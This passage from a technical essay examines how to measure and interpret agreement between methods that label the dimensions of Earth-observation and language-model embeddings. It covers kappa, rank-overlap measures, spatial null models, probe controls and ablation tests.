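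Weighted kappa divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from random pairs of labels. A dataset full of near-synonyms therefore doesn't automatically produce a high score, because its random pairs also get small penalties. But the same score can come from a few exact matches or from many near misses, so weighted kappa should be reported alongside the number of exact matches. The analyst also has to choose the penalties before looking at the labels, since it is easy to find penalties that make two methods look close.

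Near-synonyms probably explain only some of the AlphaEarth mismatches. The forests matched 14 dimensions to urban variables and 12 each to hydrology and terrain. If those were the three largest groups, as the paper's wording suggests, the forests matched at most 12 dimensions to temperature, so at least 14 of the 26 dimensions that Spearman correlation matched to temperature have a forest match in a different group. Some of those matches could still be variables closely correlated with temperature, as elevation often is, but counting them would require the dictionary and the correlations between the variables.

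### Comparing lists instead of single labels

A label keeps only the top entry in a dimension's row. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced six common measures that compare more than the top entry. Krishna, Han and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists what they would call a disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Of these, 21 mentioned a difference in the top features, 19 a difference in sign, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features of interest. All but one said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable, so the six measures use only ranks and signs.

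Krishna and colleagues compared rankings of a model's inputs. The same measures can compare rankings of the 26 variables in one dimension's row, or of the 64 dimensions in one variable's column. Here are invented signed scores for one dimension:

| Variable | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Leaf area | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Elevation | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Air temperature | +0.4 | +0.3 |
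| Soil pH | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Four of the measures use only the top k entries, ranked by absolute value. The next table uses k = 4, and its last column gives the average for random rankings with random signs.

| Measure | Definition | Example | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both methods have in common | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k in the same position on both lists | 0.50 | 0.20 |
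| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k with the same position and the same sign | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.90 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of variables that both methods put in the same order | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Both methods label this dimension "precipitation", so exact match counts it as full agreement, even though the methods give leaf area opposite signs. Analysts cannot use the sign measures on Rahman's three sets of scores, because only the Spearman scores have a sign.

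Random lists score so differently on these measures that comparing the raw values is misleading. For the top k of n variables, two random lists have on average a feature agreement of k/n and a rank agreement of 1/n. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in a dataset with only seven, where random lists would share 71% of their top five. They report that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures on this dataset, but both also have a much higher chance level. With the top three of 26 variables, the chance level for feature agreement is only 12%, so this measure would work well for AlphaEarth. It would also test Rahman's claim that the strongest relationships "converge".

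The choice of k is arbitrary, so researchers should show that their conclusions don't depend on it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. Researchers also need to state which measure of overlap they use. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear on either list. If two top-three lists share two features, feature agreement is 0.67 but Jaccard similarity is 0.50.

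Rank-biased overlap avoids a sharp cut-off. It compares the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on, and gives the first comparisons the most weight. For complete rankings of d items, Hwang and colleagues define it as

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pˡ⁻¹ Aₗ + pᵈ

where Aₗ is the share of the top l that the lists have in common, the sum runs from l = 1 to d, and p controls how quickly the weights fall. They set p to 1 − 1/d. In the example, the lists differ only in whether elevation or air temperature comes third, and RBO is 0.96. If the lists had instead swapped precipitation and leaf area at the top, RBO would be 0.80. Rank correlation is 0.90 in both cases, although only the second swap changes the label.

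Two random rankings of 26 variables would have an average RBO of 0.64 with this setting of p, so a score of 0.64 does not by itself show agreement. Hwang and colleagues account for this by comparing each measure with values from a random model. For rankings, their model starts from one shared order and disturbs it by a set amount. Reporting several measures together also helps. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports Spearman correlation, rank-biased overlap and Kendall's τ, which rescales pairwise rank agreement so that random rankings average 0 (the example's 0.90 becomes 0.80).

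### Correlating whole score matrices

Rahman's correlation of 0.45 between Spearman and forest scores uses all 1,664 cells, but two methods can have a high correlation across cells without agreeing on any label. Suppose one method scores D1 at 0.8 for precipitation and 0.7 for elevation, and D2 at 0.2 and 0.1. The other method scores D1 at 0.7 and 0.8, and D2 at 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation across the four cells is 0.95 because both methods give D1 high scores and D2 low ones, even though the first method labels both dimensions precipitation and the second labels both elevation. Correlating the scores separately for each dimension, and reporting how the 64 correlations vary, would remove the effect of some dimensions scoring higher overall than others.

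Measured agreement also depends on the type of correlation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) includes a pair of explanations with a Pearson correlation of 1 but very different rankings, which can happen when many scores are nearly tied. Another pair has a Pearson correlation of −0.83 but a Spearman correlation of 1.00, because the Spearman correlation is computed there from the ranks of the scores' absolute values. Rahman's 0.45 is a Pearson correlation, which a few very large forest importances can dominate, so a rank correlation might be noticeably different.

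A low correlation doesn't prove that two methods' scores contain different information. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* tests for shared information by taking 2,000 random pairs of training documents for each test case. A simple model uses the difference between one method's scores for the two documents to predict which document the other method ranks higher. The study fits the model on 80% of the pairs and tests it on the rest. An analyst could do the same with pairs of variables in the AlphaEarth matrices.

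### How well does each method agree with itself?

A method that gives different labels on a second run can't be expected to match another method closely. Hwang and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs of SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values. SHAP fills in absent inputs from a sample of background data, so they drew a new sample of 100 rows for each of five runs and kept the trained model and the input fixed. With a transformer model on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The feature with the highest average importance came first in only 70.2% of single runs, compared with 96 to 97% on two much smaller datasets. On the borrower dataset, even a method that always named this feature would therefore match a single SHAP run only about 70% of the time.

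This instability was visible only with some measures. When Hwang and colleagues used the ordinary distance between the lists of scores, the share of comparisons that exceeded their random baseline rounded to 0%. When they compared the top three features in the same test, the share was 49%. Small changes in the scores were enough to reorder features that were nearly tied, and AlphaEarth labels have the same weakness wherever two variables are nearly tied.

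For correlations, there is a standard correction for unreliability:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of method 1 × reliability of method 2)

A method's reliability is the correlation between its scores from two separate samples. Suppose Spearman's reliability is 0.96, close to the average year-to-year correlation of Rahman's profiles, and the forests' reliability is 0.60. The 0.60 is invented, because Rahman does not report how well the forest scores repeat. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.45 for these reliabilities gives 0.45 / √(0.96 × 0.60), or 0.59. With the same reliabilities, two methods that measured the same thing would show a correlation of only 0.76. If the forests' reliability were 0.90, the corrected value would be 0.48, so most of the gap between the observed correlation and perfect agreement would be a real difference between the scores.

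The correction assumes that the two methods' errors are independent. When both methods use the same places, chance features of that sample affect both results, which can raise the observed correlation and make the corrected value too high. The corrected value can also exceed 1 when the reliabilities are poorly estimated.

Reliability also depends on which steps the analyst repeats. Hwang and colleagues separately varied the random seeds for training the model and for explaining it. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the small datasets, while the explanation's sampling caused more on the large ones. For Rahman's forests, an analyst should repeat the choice of places, the training and the shuffling. Redundant dimensions are a particular concern because a retrained forest could rely on a different one of them.

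A score can be reliable without being accurate. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random background sample with a summary made by clustering the data. The results varied much less between runs, but many were further from a reference calculation that used all the background data.

### Why a million map points are not a million observations

With a million independent samples, a correlation of 0.0033 is enough for a p-value below 0.001. But neighbouring places resemble each other, so a million map points carry far less information than a million independent samples.

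The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, enough for about 200 of the 2° blocks that Rahman used in cross-validation. If each block counted as one independent observation, a correlation would need to reach roughly 0.23 for the same p-value. Climate often varies over longer distances. With patches 500 km across, there would be only 32 observations and the threshold would be roughly 0.55. A57's correlation of 0.78 with precipitation is well above both thresholds. But 34 dimensions have a correlation above 0.5, and the weaker ones might not reach the second threshold. Each label is also based on the largest of 26 correlations, which raises the threshold further because the largest of many chance correlations is bigger than a typical one.

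Block resampling gives more realistic uncertainty estimates. The analyst divides the map into blocks, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, and recalculates every score, label and kappa. Each block includes all seven years of data for every place in it. Repeating this many times shows how often each dimension keeps its label and how much kappa varies. The blocks must be larger than the distance over which the variables stay similar, but if they are too large, there will be too few to resample.

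To test whether a relationship could be accidental, the analyst needs a null, meaning data in which no real relationship exists. Shuffling rainfall values among places is a poor null because it turns a smooth map into noise, and noise rarely correlates with anything. Surrogate maps are fairer:

1. Generate random maps that have the same spread of values as the real map and are equally smooth, but whose wet and dry areas fall in random places.
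2. Generate surrogates for all 26 variables together, so that they keep their correlations with one another.
3. Calculate the score matrix and labels from the surrogates with each method.
4. Count how often the surrogates produce correlations, or numbers of matching labels, as high as the real ones.

The last step could change the conclusion about the 11 matches. Kappa assumes that the two methods' labels would be independent if there were no real relationship. But two smooth maps often correlate by chance, and the same chance correlation would affect both methods because they use the same places. They might then agree on more than 2.5 labels even if the embedding were unrelated to all the variables. The drawback is the extra computation, since every set of surrogates needs 26 new forests. Surrogates are also imperfect if they are equally smooth everywhere, because real rainfall varies sharply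 in mountains and gradually across plains.

### The same problem in time

*Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) shows what happens when a null ignores this kind of dependence. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that predicts how fluids and similar systems evolve. They searched the autoencoder's 22,528 features for ones that follow enstrophy, a measure of the total amount of swirling in a flow. For one simulation of fluid layers sliding past each other, they added up each feature's activity at every time step and correlated the totals with enstrophy.

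The best feature had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To estimate the effect of chance, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values among the time steps 100 times and used the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, 0.30, as a threshold. About 10% of the features (roughly 2,250) passed it according to the main text, or 6% (roughly 1,350) according to a figure caption. Chance should produce about 225. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that a correlation with enstrophy is not enough to identify the features that matter.

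The shuffled null was probably too easy to beat. Enstrophy changes gradually as a flow develops, so it will often correlate strongly with any feature that slowly rises or falls during the simulation, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Shuffling destroys the gradual change in enstrophy, so the null does not include these accidental correlations.

A common approximation shows the size of the effect. If two series have correlations of a and b between one time step and the next, then n time steps are worth about

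n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. The paper doesn't give the number of time steps in the correlation, but its p-value of 3.33 × 10⁻³¹ implies about 105 to 110. If a and b were both 0.9, these would be worth only 11 independent steps, and the 99th percentile for unrelated series would be about 0.7. At 0.95 they would be worth five or six, and it would be about 0.9, higher than the best feature's 0.85. Whether that feature passes a fair test therefore depends on how smooth the two series are.

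Rosenfeld and Sonnewald report another result that fits this explanation. They repeated the ranking, apparently using the rate of change of enstrophy instead of enstrophy itself, and the best correlation fell to 0.50, barely above a new threshold of 0.48. A slow trend has much less influence on a rate of change. This isn't proof, because a feature could also correlate with enstrophy without correlating with its rate of change.

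A better null for time series shifts the whole enstrophy series by a random number of steps and moves the end to the beginning, which keeps nearly all of its smoothness. Another correlates the features with enstrophy from a different simulation. If those correlations are just as high, the features follow something common to all such flows as they age, not the swirling in this one. With either null, the analyst should record the highest correlation among all 22,528 features for each surrogate series. The best real feature should be compared with those maxima rather than with a threshold for a single feature, because it was picked from thousands.

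### What a comparison should report

Besides the assumptions behind each method, a comparison of dimension labels should report at least the following:

- the full score matrix for each method, before and after any scaling, with signs where they exist;
- the number of exact matches for every pair of methods, with each method's label frequencies;
- kappa with an interval that allows for related dimensions, calculated separately for strong and weak dimensions;
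- the gap between the two highest scores in each row, and the overlap between the top few variables next to its value for random lists;
- the correlation between methods within each row;
- how often each method repeats its own labels in new regions and after retraining;
- the null, including whether it keeps the data's smoothness in space and time and allows for picking the best of many scores.

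## Does agreement show that a label is right?

Spearman correlation and the random forests gave the same label to each of 11 AlphaEarth dimensions. The more often the two methods make the same mistake, the less their agreement supports those labels.

Suppose every dimension had one correct label among the 26 variables, and each method found it 40% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the other 25 variables. Both methods would be right for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of dimensions and would give the same wrong label for 0.6 × 0.6 / 25 = 1.4%. They would agree on 17.4% of dimensions, almost exactly the rate in Rahman's study, and 92% of the shared labels would be right.

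Now suppose that something, such as a related variable with a more accurate map, leads both methods to the same wrong label for 10% of the dimensions. To agree on 17% overall, each method would need to be right for about 24% of the other dimensions, and only 30% of the shared labels would be right. The number of matches is the same in both cases, so we need outside evidence to judge which is closer to the truth.

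### The case for consensus

Researchers who study language models have tried to use agreement as a substitute for known answers. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six methods for finding the neurons that carry a linguistic concept, such as "noun". A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers that a layer of the model produces for each word, so it corresponds to an embedding dimension. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, and the methods were:

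- Probeless, which subtracts a neuron's average value on all other words from its average on words with the concept;
- IoU, which measures the overlap between the words that activate a neuron strongly and the words with the concept;
- three linear classifiers, with a lasso penalty, a ridge penalty, and both (the elastic net);
- a Gaussian classifier, which fits bell-shaped distributions to the neurons' values and selects neurons one at a time.

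The usual way to judge such methods is to train a new classifier on the neurons they pick. Fan and colleagues showed that this test is weak. With 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons, the classifier was 92% accurate, compared with 95% to 98% for neurons from the four methods they tested. Ridge came first every time, probably because it picks neurons by training a linear classifier itself.

They proposed a vote instead. Their average overlap measures how many top neurons a method shares with each of the others. Their second score, NeuronVote, merges the methods' rankings into one list and compares each method with that list. These are the results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in three layers:

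| Method | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Probeless and the elastic net shared up to 66% of their top neurons, the elastic net and lasso up to 64%, and Probeless and lasso 55%. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method, and random choice shared under 3%. The 66% overlap is the best argument for consensus, because Probeless scores each neuron separately while the elastic net uses all of them together, and methods that work differently are less likely to make the same mistake.

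Fan and colleagues raise the main objection to relying on agreement. If most of the voting methods "form a lobby", meaning that they always produce similar rankings, they can outvote a method that is right. Fan and colleagues' remedy is to include many different methods and inspect the overlap between every pair. They consider it more a theoretical than a practical possibility that a good method would find entirely different neurons.

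A method's share of the vote can depend on the layer and on which other methods are voting, as well as on its quality. Lasso and the elastic net share a penalty, so each gains votes from the other. Fan and colleagues found that ridge did poorly in the BERT vote but came second in the last layer of both RoBERTa and XLM-R. They suggest that neurons in those layers are highly correlated, which suits ridge.

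A majority can also be wrong without noise. In the invented landscape where D1 was defined as precipitation, gradients, permutation importance and drop-and-refit importance all labelled it "elevation". A majority vote across these three methods and correlation would have chosen that wrong label by three to one.

### A winning method with a known weakness

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 ways of scoring a neuron's label. One check randomly deletes half of a concept's labels from the data, which makes the concept too narrow. Another adds labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases, but only five pass both checks: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two measures of classification accuracy (the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve).

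One of the scores that failed is the difference between a neuron's average value with and without the concept. Probeless, the method that won the vote, uses the same formula. Deleting labels could leave this score almost unchanged. If half of the nouns lose their label at random, the average over the nouns that are still labeled stays about the same. If nouns are a small share of all words, the average over the words without the label also barely changes.

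Fan and colleagues used Probeless to rank neurons for a given concept, not to choose between concepts for a given neuron, so this weakness doesn't invalidate the result of the vote. It would matter for labelling an AlphaEarth dimension, which means choosing between variables.

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to cats and dogs. If we score a label by the share of activating images that match it, "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. If we score it by the share of matching images that activate the neuron, "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get a perfect score. Two methods with the same bias can therefore agree on a label that is too broad or too narrow.

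### Why 66% and 17% are not comparable

The language-model and AlphaEarth figures measure agreement differently, so the fourfold gap between them doesn't mean that methods agree four times as well on language models. Fan and colleagues started from a concept and ranked neurons, which compares scores within a column of the score matrix. Rahman started from a dimension and ranked variables, which compares scores within a row. The 66% also counts any neuron that appears in both methods' top sets, so two methods could reach it without ever agreeing on the best neuron. An AlphaEarth label counts as a match only if both methods rank the same variable first for that dimension.

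The 66% is also the highest figure among 15 pairs of methods, only two of which exceed 60%, while the 17% comes from a single pair. A fairer comparison would count how many of each variable's top five AlphaEarth dimensions are the same under Spearman correlation and the forests. Random choice would give an overlap of 8%. Rahman does not report the actual overlap.

### A system with known equations

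For a few physical systems, researchers can calculate what an explanation should be. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz system, whose state consists of three numbers:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

They trained a neural network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it reached an R² of 0.9999. They then used seven methods to measure how each of the three inputs affects each of the three outputs. These effects can also be calculated from the equations, independently of the network. For example, raising x by one unit changes the growth rate of y by 28 − z, so the effect is positive when z is below 28 and negative when it is above. Following such effects over the whole forecast period gives the exact slope of each output with respect to each input.

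Higgs and colleagues turned these slopes into three references, one for each way of defining an explanation. Together with the seven methods, that makes ten sets of scores, which fell into three families:

| Family | Methods | Reference from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Plain gradient | The slope |
| Attribution with an implicit baseline | Gradient times input; three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation | The slope times the input |
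| Attribution with an explicit baseline | Integrated gradients; Shapley values | The slope averaged along a path from the baseline, times the distance from it |

(Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a prediction back through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it.)

Plain gradients are almost uncorrelated with the implicit-baseline family when the scores keep their signs. A vote among the seven methods would favour the implicit-baseline family simply because it has four members. Plain gradients would look like an outlier, even though they match their own reference.

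Higgs and colleagues used four criteria to compare the scores with the references at 500 states. The scores had the right sign in 90% to 100% of cases when the reference matched the method's family, and in 65% to 76% when it did not. The sizes of the scores separated the families more clearly. With one exception, their correlation with the reference was 0.86 to 0.99 when the families matched, compared with 0.19 to 0.33 when they differed. A version of relevance propagation that passes on only positive contributions fell outside the range for its own family, so belonging to a family does not guarantee close agreement.

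The other two criteria were whether a method picked the most influential of the three inputs, and whether it ranked all three correctly. Each family again did best against its own reference. Picking the top input is a coarse test, since a random guess is right a third of the time. It can also make a good method look bad if the method swaps two nearly tied inputs, as can happen with AlphaEarth labels.

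Accurate forecasts did not guarantee accurate explanations. For six of the seven methods, explanations were closest to their references in states where small disturbances grow much faster in some directions than in others. Forecast errors tended to be larger in those states, though the link was weak (a Spearman correlation of 0.23). In calmer states errors grow slowly, so a network can forecast well even if its slopes are wrong. This is a reason not to trust a probe's gradients just because its R² is high.

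The Lorenz study explains how much each of a model's inputs matters. Those inputs already have names, unlike the dimensions of an embedding. No equation links A57 to rainfall, so nobody can calculate a reference for its label in this way. The study's references also describe the physical system rather than the network, so a mismatch can come from what the network learned even if the explanation is exact. Higgs and colleagues describe an example from a study by Tian and colleagues of the weather model GraphCast, whose gradients were numerically exact but overestimated the effect of moisture tenfold.

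### Planting the variables

An analyst can build an artificial embedding from chosen variables, so that the correct answers for its dimensions are known, and check whether a method recovers those variables. Joshi and colleagues did this for a common score that pairs each variable with one dimension and averages the correlations of the pairs. When the variables were strongly correlated, the score reached 0.97 even for embeddings in which every dimension mixed several variables.

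If a dimension is the sum of two variables with equal variance and correlation ρ, its correlation with each of them is √((1 + ρ)/2). This is 0.71 when the variables are uncorrelated and 0.95 when ρ is 0.8, so in the second case the dimension looks almost like a copy of either variable.

Joshi and colleagues also tested embeddings of random numbers. The strongest correlation between a variable and any of m random dimensions grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n), where n is the number of independent samples. For 64 dimensions, this is 0.09 with 1,000 samples, 0.20 with the 200 map blocks that might count as independent in the United States, and 0.51 with 32 larger patches.

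Planted tests can give different verdicts on similar methods. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) recommends random forests as the best all-round basis for scoring how cleanly an embedding separates known variables, and reports that the lasso version can fail. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) warns that boosted trees, a related method, give most dimensions an importance of zero, so a large embedding can appear to have one variable per dimension even when it separates nothing. Mutual information does not have this fault. A planted test is therefore most useful when it copies the size and correlations of the real embedding.

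For AlphaEarth, an analyst could build 64 artificial dimensions from the real maps of Rahman's 26 variables, including near-copies, mixtures and noise. Running all three methods on these dimensions would show how often a shared label is right, the number missing from the calculation at the start of this section.

The analyst would first have to define the right answer for a mixture. If the formula is nonlinear, a variable's importance can differ from place to place. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) handles this by changing one input at a time and calculating its true contribution for each case.

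### Random labels

A flexible probe can succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the embeddings of the language model ELMo. As a control, they also assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these random labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

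| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes are equally accurate, but the network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the embedding, because the network does almost as well on random labels. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective under the control (31.4 against 26.0).

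Later work questions how to interpret the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control rewards pure memorising, because a word such as "love" always has the same label in it but can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the embedding as well as the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that the control does not suit the paper's task of counting characters, because a probe can't solve that task by memorising a label for each word.

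*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but the type of random label matters. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels completely for 13 language models, and accuracy fell from between 69% and 91% to about 33%, which is chance level for three classes. This test rules out some errors but is easy to pass. A rainfall probe that only recognises which part of the country a place is in would pass too, because it could not predict completely shuffled rainfall values.

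*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses stricter controls. Its probes predict success or failure from a language model's internal states, but a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position in the sequence. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes in the main comparison scored higher than the second control. The average margin was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

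The same idea would work on a map, with blocks of land in place of positions. Giving each block one random rainfall value would show how well a probe can memorise regions. Shuffling real rainfall among the places inside each block would keep the block's average but remove the pattern within it. A probe that predicted the real values no better than the shuffled ones would be using only the block each place is in.

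When data cover several years, each place should also keep its own sequence of values. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does something similar by swapping whole sequences of labels instead of single labels. In its test on parity (whether a count is odd or even), control accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while the real probes were almost perfect.

These controls test whether the embedding carries the information, but they can't show whether A57 should be named "precipitation" or "leaf area", because both variables would pass.

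### Models trained on one known sensor

Rahman's *Mini-JEPA Foundation Model Fleet Enables Agentic Hydrologic Intelligence* offers a more realistic test than an artificial embedding. Rahman trained five small models with the same design and 64 dimensions each, using data from 9,704 patches of the contiguous United States. Each model was trained on only one kind of data, so we know what information was available to it.

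| Training data | Variable it predicts best | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Day and night land surface temperature | Mean annual temperature | 0.97 |
| Elevation, slope, aspect and three soil properties | Elevation | 0.97 |
| Optical images from four parts of the year | Annual precipitation | 0.81 |
| Optical images, yearly median | Aridity | 0.73 |
| Radar images | Annual precipitation | 0.62 |

Rahman concludes that each model best predicts the variable its sensor physically observes. This is fair for the temperature and elevation models, although elevation was itself one of the inputs. It is too strong for the other three, because neither optical nor radar images of the land measure rainfall or aridity. Those models must infer them from effects on plants and soil. Rahman points out that the best model for precipitation is the one that captures seasonal changes in vegetation, not the radar model,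 which is sensitive to moisture.

The terrain and soil model was not trained on soil moisture data, yet it predicts soil moisture with an R² of 0.52, compared with 0.49 for AlphaEarth. Every labelling method might match one of its dimensions to soil moisture. The label would correctly describe how the two vary together, but it would be wrong to say that the model had measured soil moisture. Methods can agree on a label in either case, so we have to check the training data to tell whether a model measured a variable or only learned something that varies with it.

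The published results concern whole embeddings and do not show how often the Spearman and forest labels agree. Other researchers could calculate this, because Rahman archived the trained models and the data. They could also retrain a model from a different random start in a few hours on one graphics card and see which labels reappear, but nobody outside Google can retrain AlphaEarth.

### Testing what a label predicts

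If a label is right, it should predict how the dimension behaves on new data. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested labels for 64 neurons of an image model on new pictures from Google Images. It confirmed 32 labels, meaning that at least 80% of pictures of the labelled concept activated the neuron. For 29 of these labels, the neuron also responded significantly more strongly to pictures of the concept than to other pictures.

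Even a confirmed label can be far from specific. The neuron labelled "snowy mountain" responded to 95% of pictures of snowy mountains, but also to 53% of other pictures. A similar test for A57 would check whether it still follows rainfall on another continent, and whether it follows rainfall more closely than it follows leaf area there.

A stricter test changes the dimension and measures what happens to the model's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, used a label to predict a neuron's value for each new image, then put the predicted value into the network in place of the real one. Their ablation score is

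1 − (change in loss with the predicted value) / (change in loss with the neuron's average value)

A perfect label scores 1, and a label no better than the average scores 0. For neurons in the image model ResNet-50, labels from three methods averaged between 0.014 and 0.022. A later method, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, reached 0.073. These results are for older models and methods, but they show that a plausible label may capture little of a neuron's effect.

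One reason methods can agree on a wrong label is that many of them derive it from the images that activate a neuron most. The top 100 images accounted for only 1.5% of a neuron's effect on the network. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest values and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Correlations such as Rahman's use the full range of values, so they avoid this particular mistake.

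A similar test of A57 would replace it with a value predicted from rainfall and measure how much the output of a later model changes. If that model is a linear probe, the result depends only on r, the correlation between A57 and rainfall. The best straight-line prediction leaves 1 − r² of A57's variance unexplained, whereas replacing A57 with its average leaves all of it unexplained. The probe multiplies both errors by the same weight, so using the prediction instead of the average reduces the squared change in output by a fraction r². This fraction is the test's score, and it is about 0.61 for a correlation of 0.78. The test therefore adds no information beyond the correlation unless the later model is nonlinear.

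The result also depends on which model the analyst changes. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) points out that importance matrices use only a model's encoder, so they show which dimensions correlate with known variables but not which ones affect the decoder's output. Testing those effects in AlphaEarth requires its decoders, which Google has not released.

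A small effect from removing a dimension does not prove that it lacks the information either, because other dimensions may hold the same information. *Refit the Probe* makes this point about directions in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". An analyst who removes A57 should therefore train a new probe on the remaining dimensions before concluding anything about the information. Testing groups of dimensions would be more thorough, but Sajjad and colleagues note that this requires trying every combination, and 64 dimensions have about 18 billion billion combinations.

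### Agreement and the three meanings of "encodes"

Agreement between labels has almost no bearing on how well an embedding predicts physical variables. An embedding can predict rainfall very well even if no two methods agree on any dimension's label. The right evidence for how well it predicts is its accuracy in held-out regions, together with controls that use random labels.

If a label means that a dimension covaries with a variable, the correlation between them settles whether the label is right for the places in the sample. A26 has a correlation of −0.74 with tree cover even if the random forests give it a different label. When the random forests give the same label, they also show that the dimension helps predict the variable alongside the other 63 dimensions, though a related variable could still be a better name. A second estimate of the same quantity could seriously challenge a covariation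 label, for example if the Spearman correlation in another region had the opposite sign.

A claim that a model uses a dimension applies only to that model. If gradients and permutation importance both rank A57 high for rainfall in the same network, that is good evidence that the network relies on A57. Agreement between a forest and a separately trained transformer suggests that the dimension is useful to different kinds of model, but it doesn't show that AlphaEarth's decoders use it. Some disagreement is also to be expected on theoretical grounds. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of intuitive requirements at once.

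It is therefore better to choose a method for its purpose than to look for a label that every method supports.

| Purpose | Suitable method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the embedding carries information about a variable | A probe on all dimensions, scored by R² | Held-out regions; random labels with a realistic spatial pattern |
| Describe what changes across a map as a dimension rises | Spearman correlation with its sign, plus mutual information for curves that turn round | Other regions; the variables that came second and third |
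| Choose a few dimensions for a task | Lasso, or refitting without each dimension | A new model trained only on the chosen dimensions |
| Explain which dimensions a particular model relies on | Permutation importance or standardised gradients, calculated on that model | The change in output when realistic values replace the dimension |
| Describe one place in words | A probe's prediction for that place, with its likely error | Local measurements, where they exist |
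| Find out what AlphaEarth itself does with a dimension | Changing the dimension and decoding the result | Requires the original decoders |
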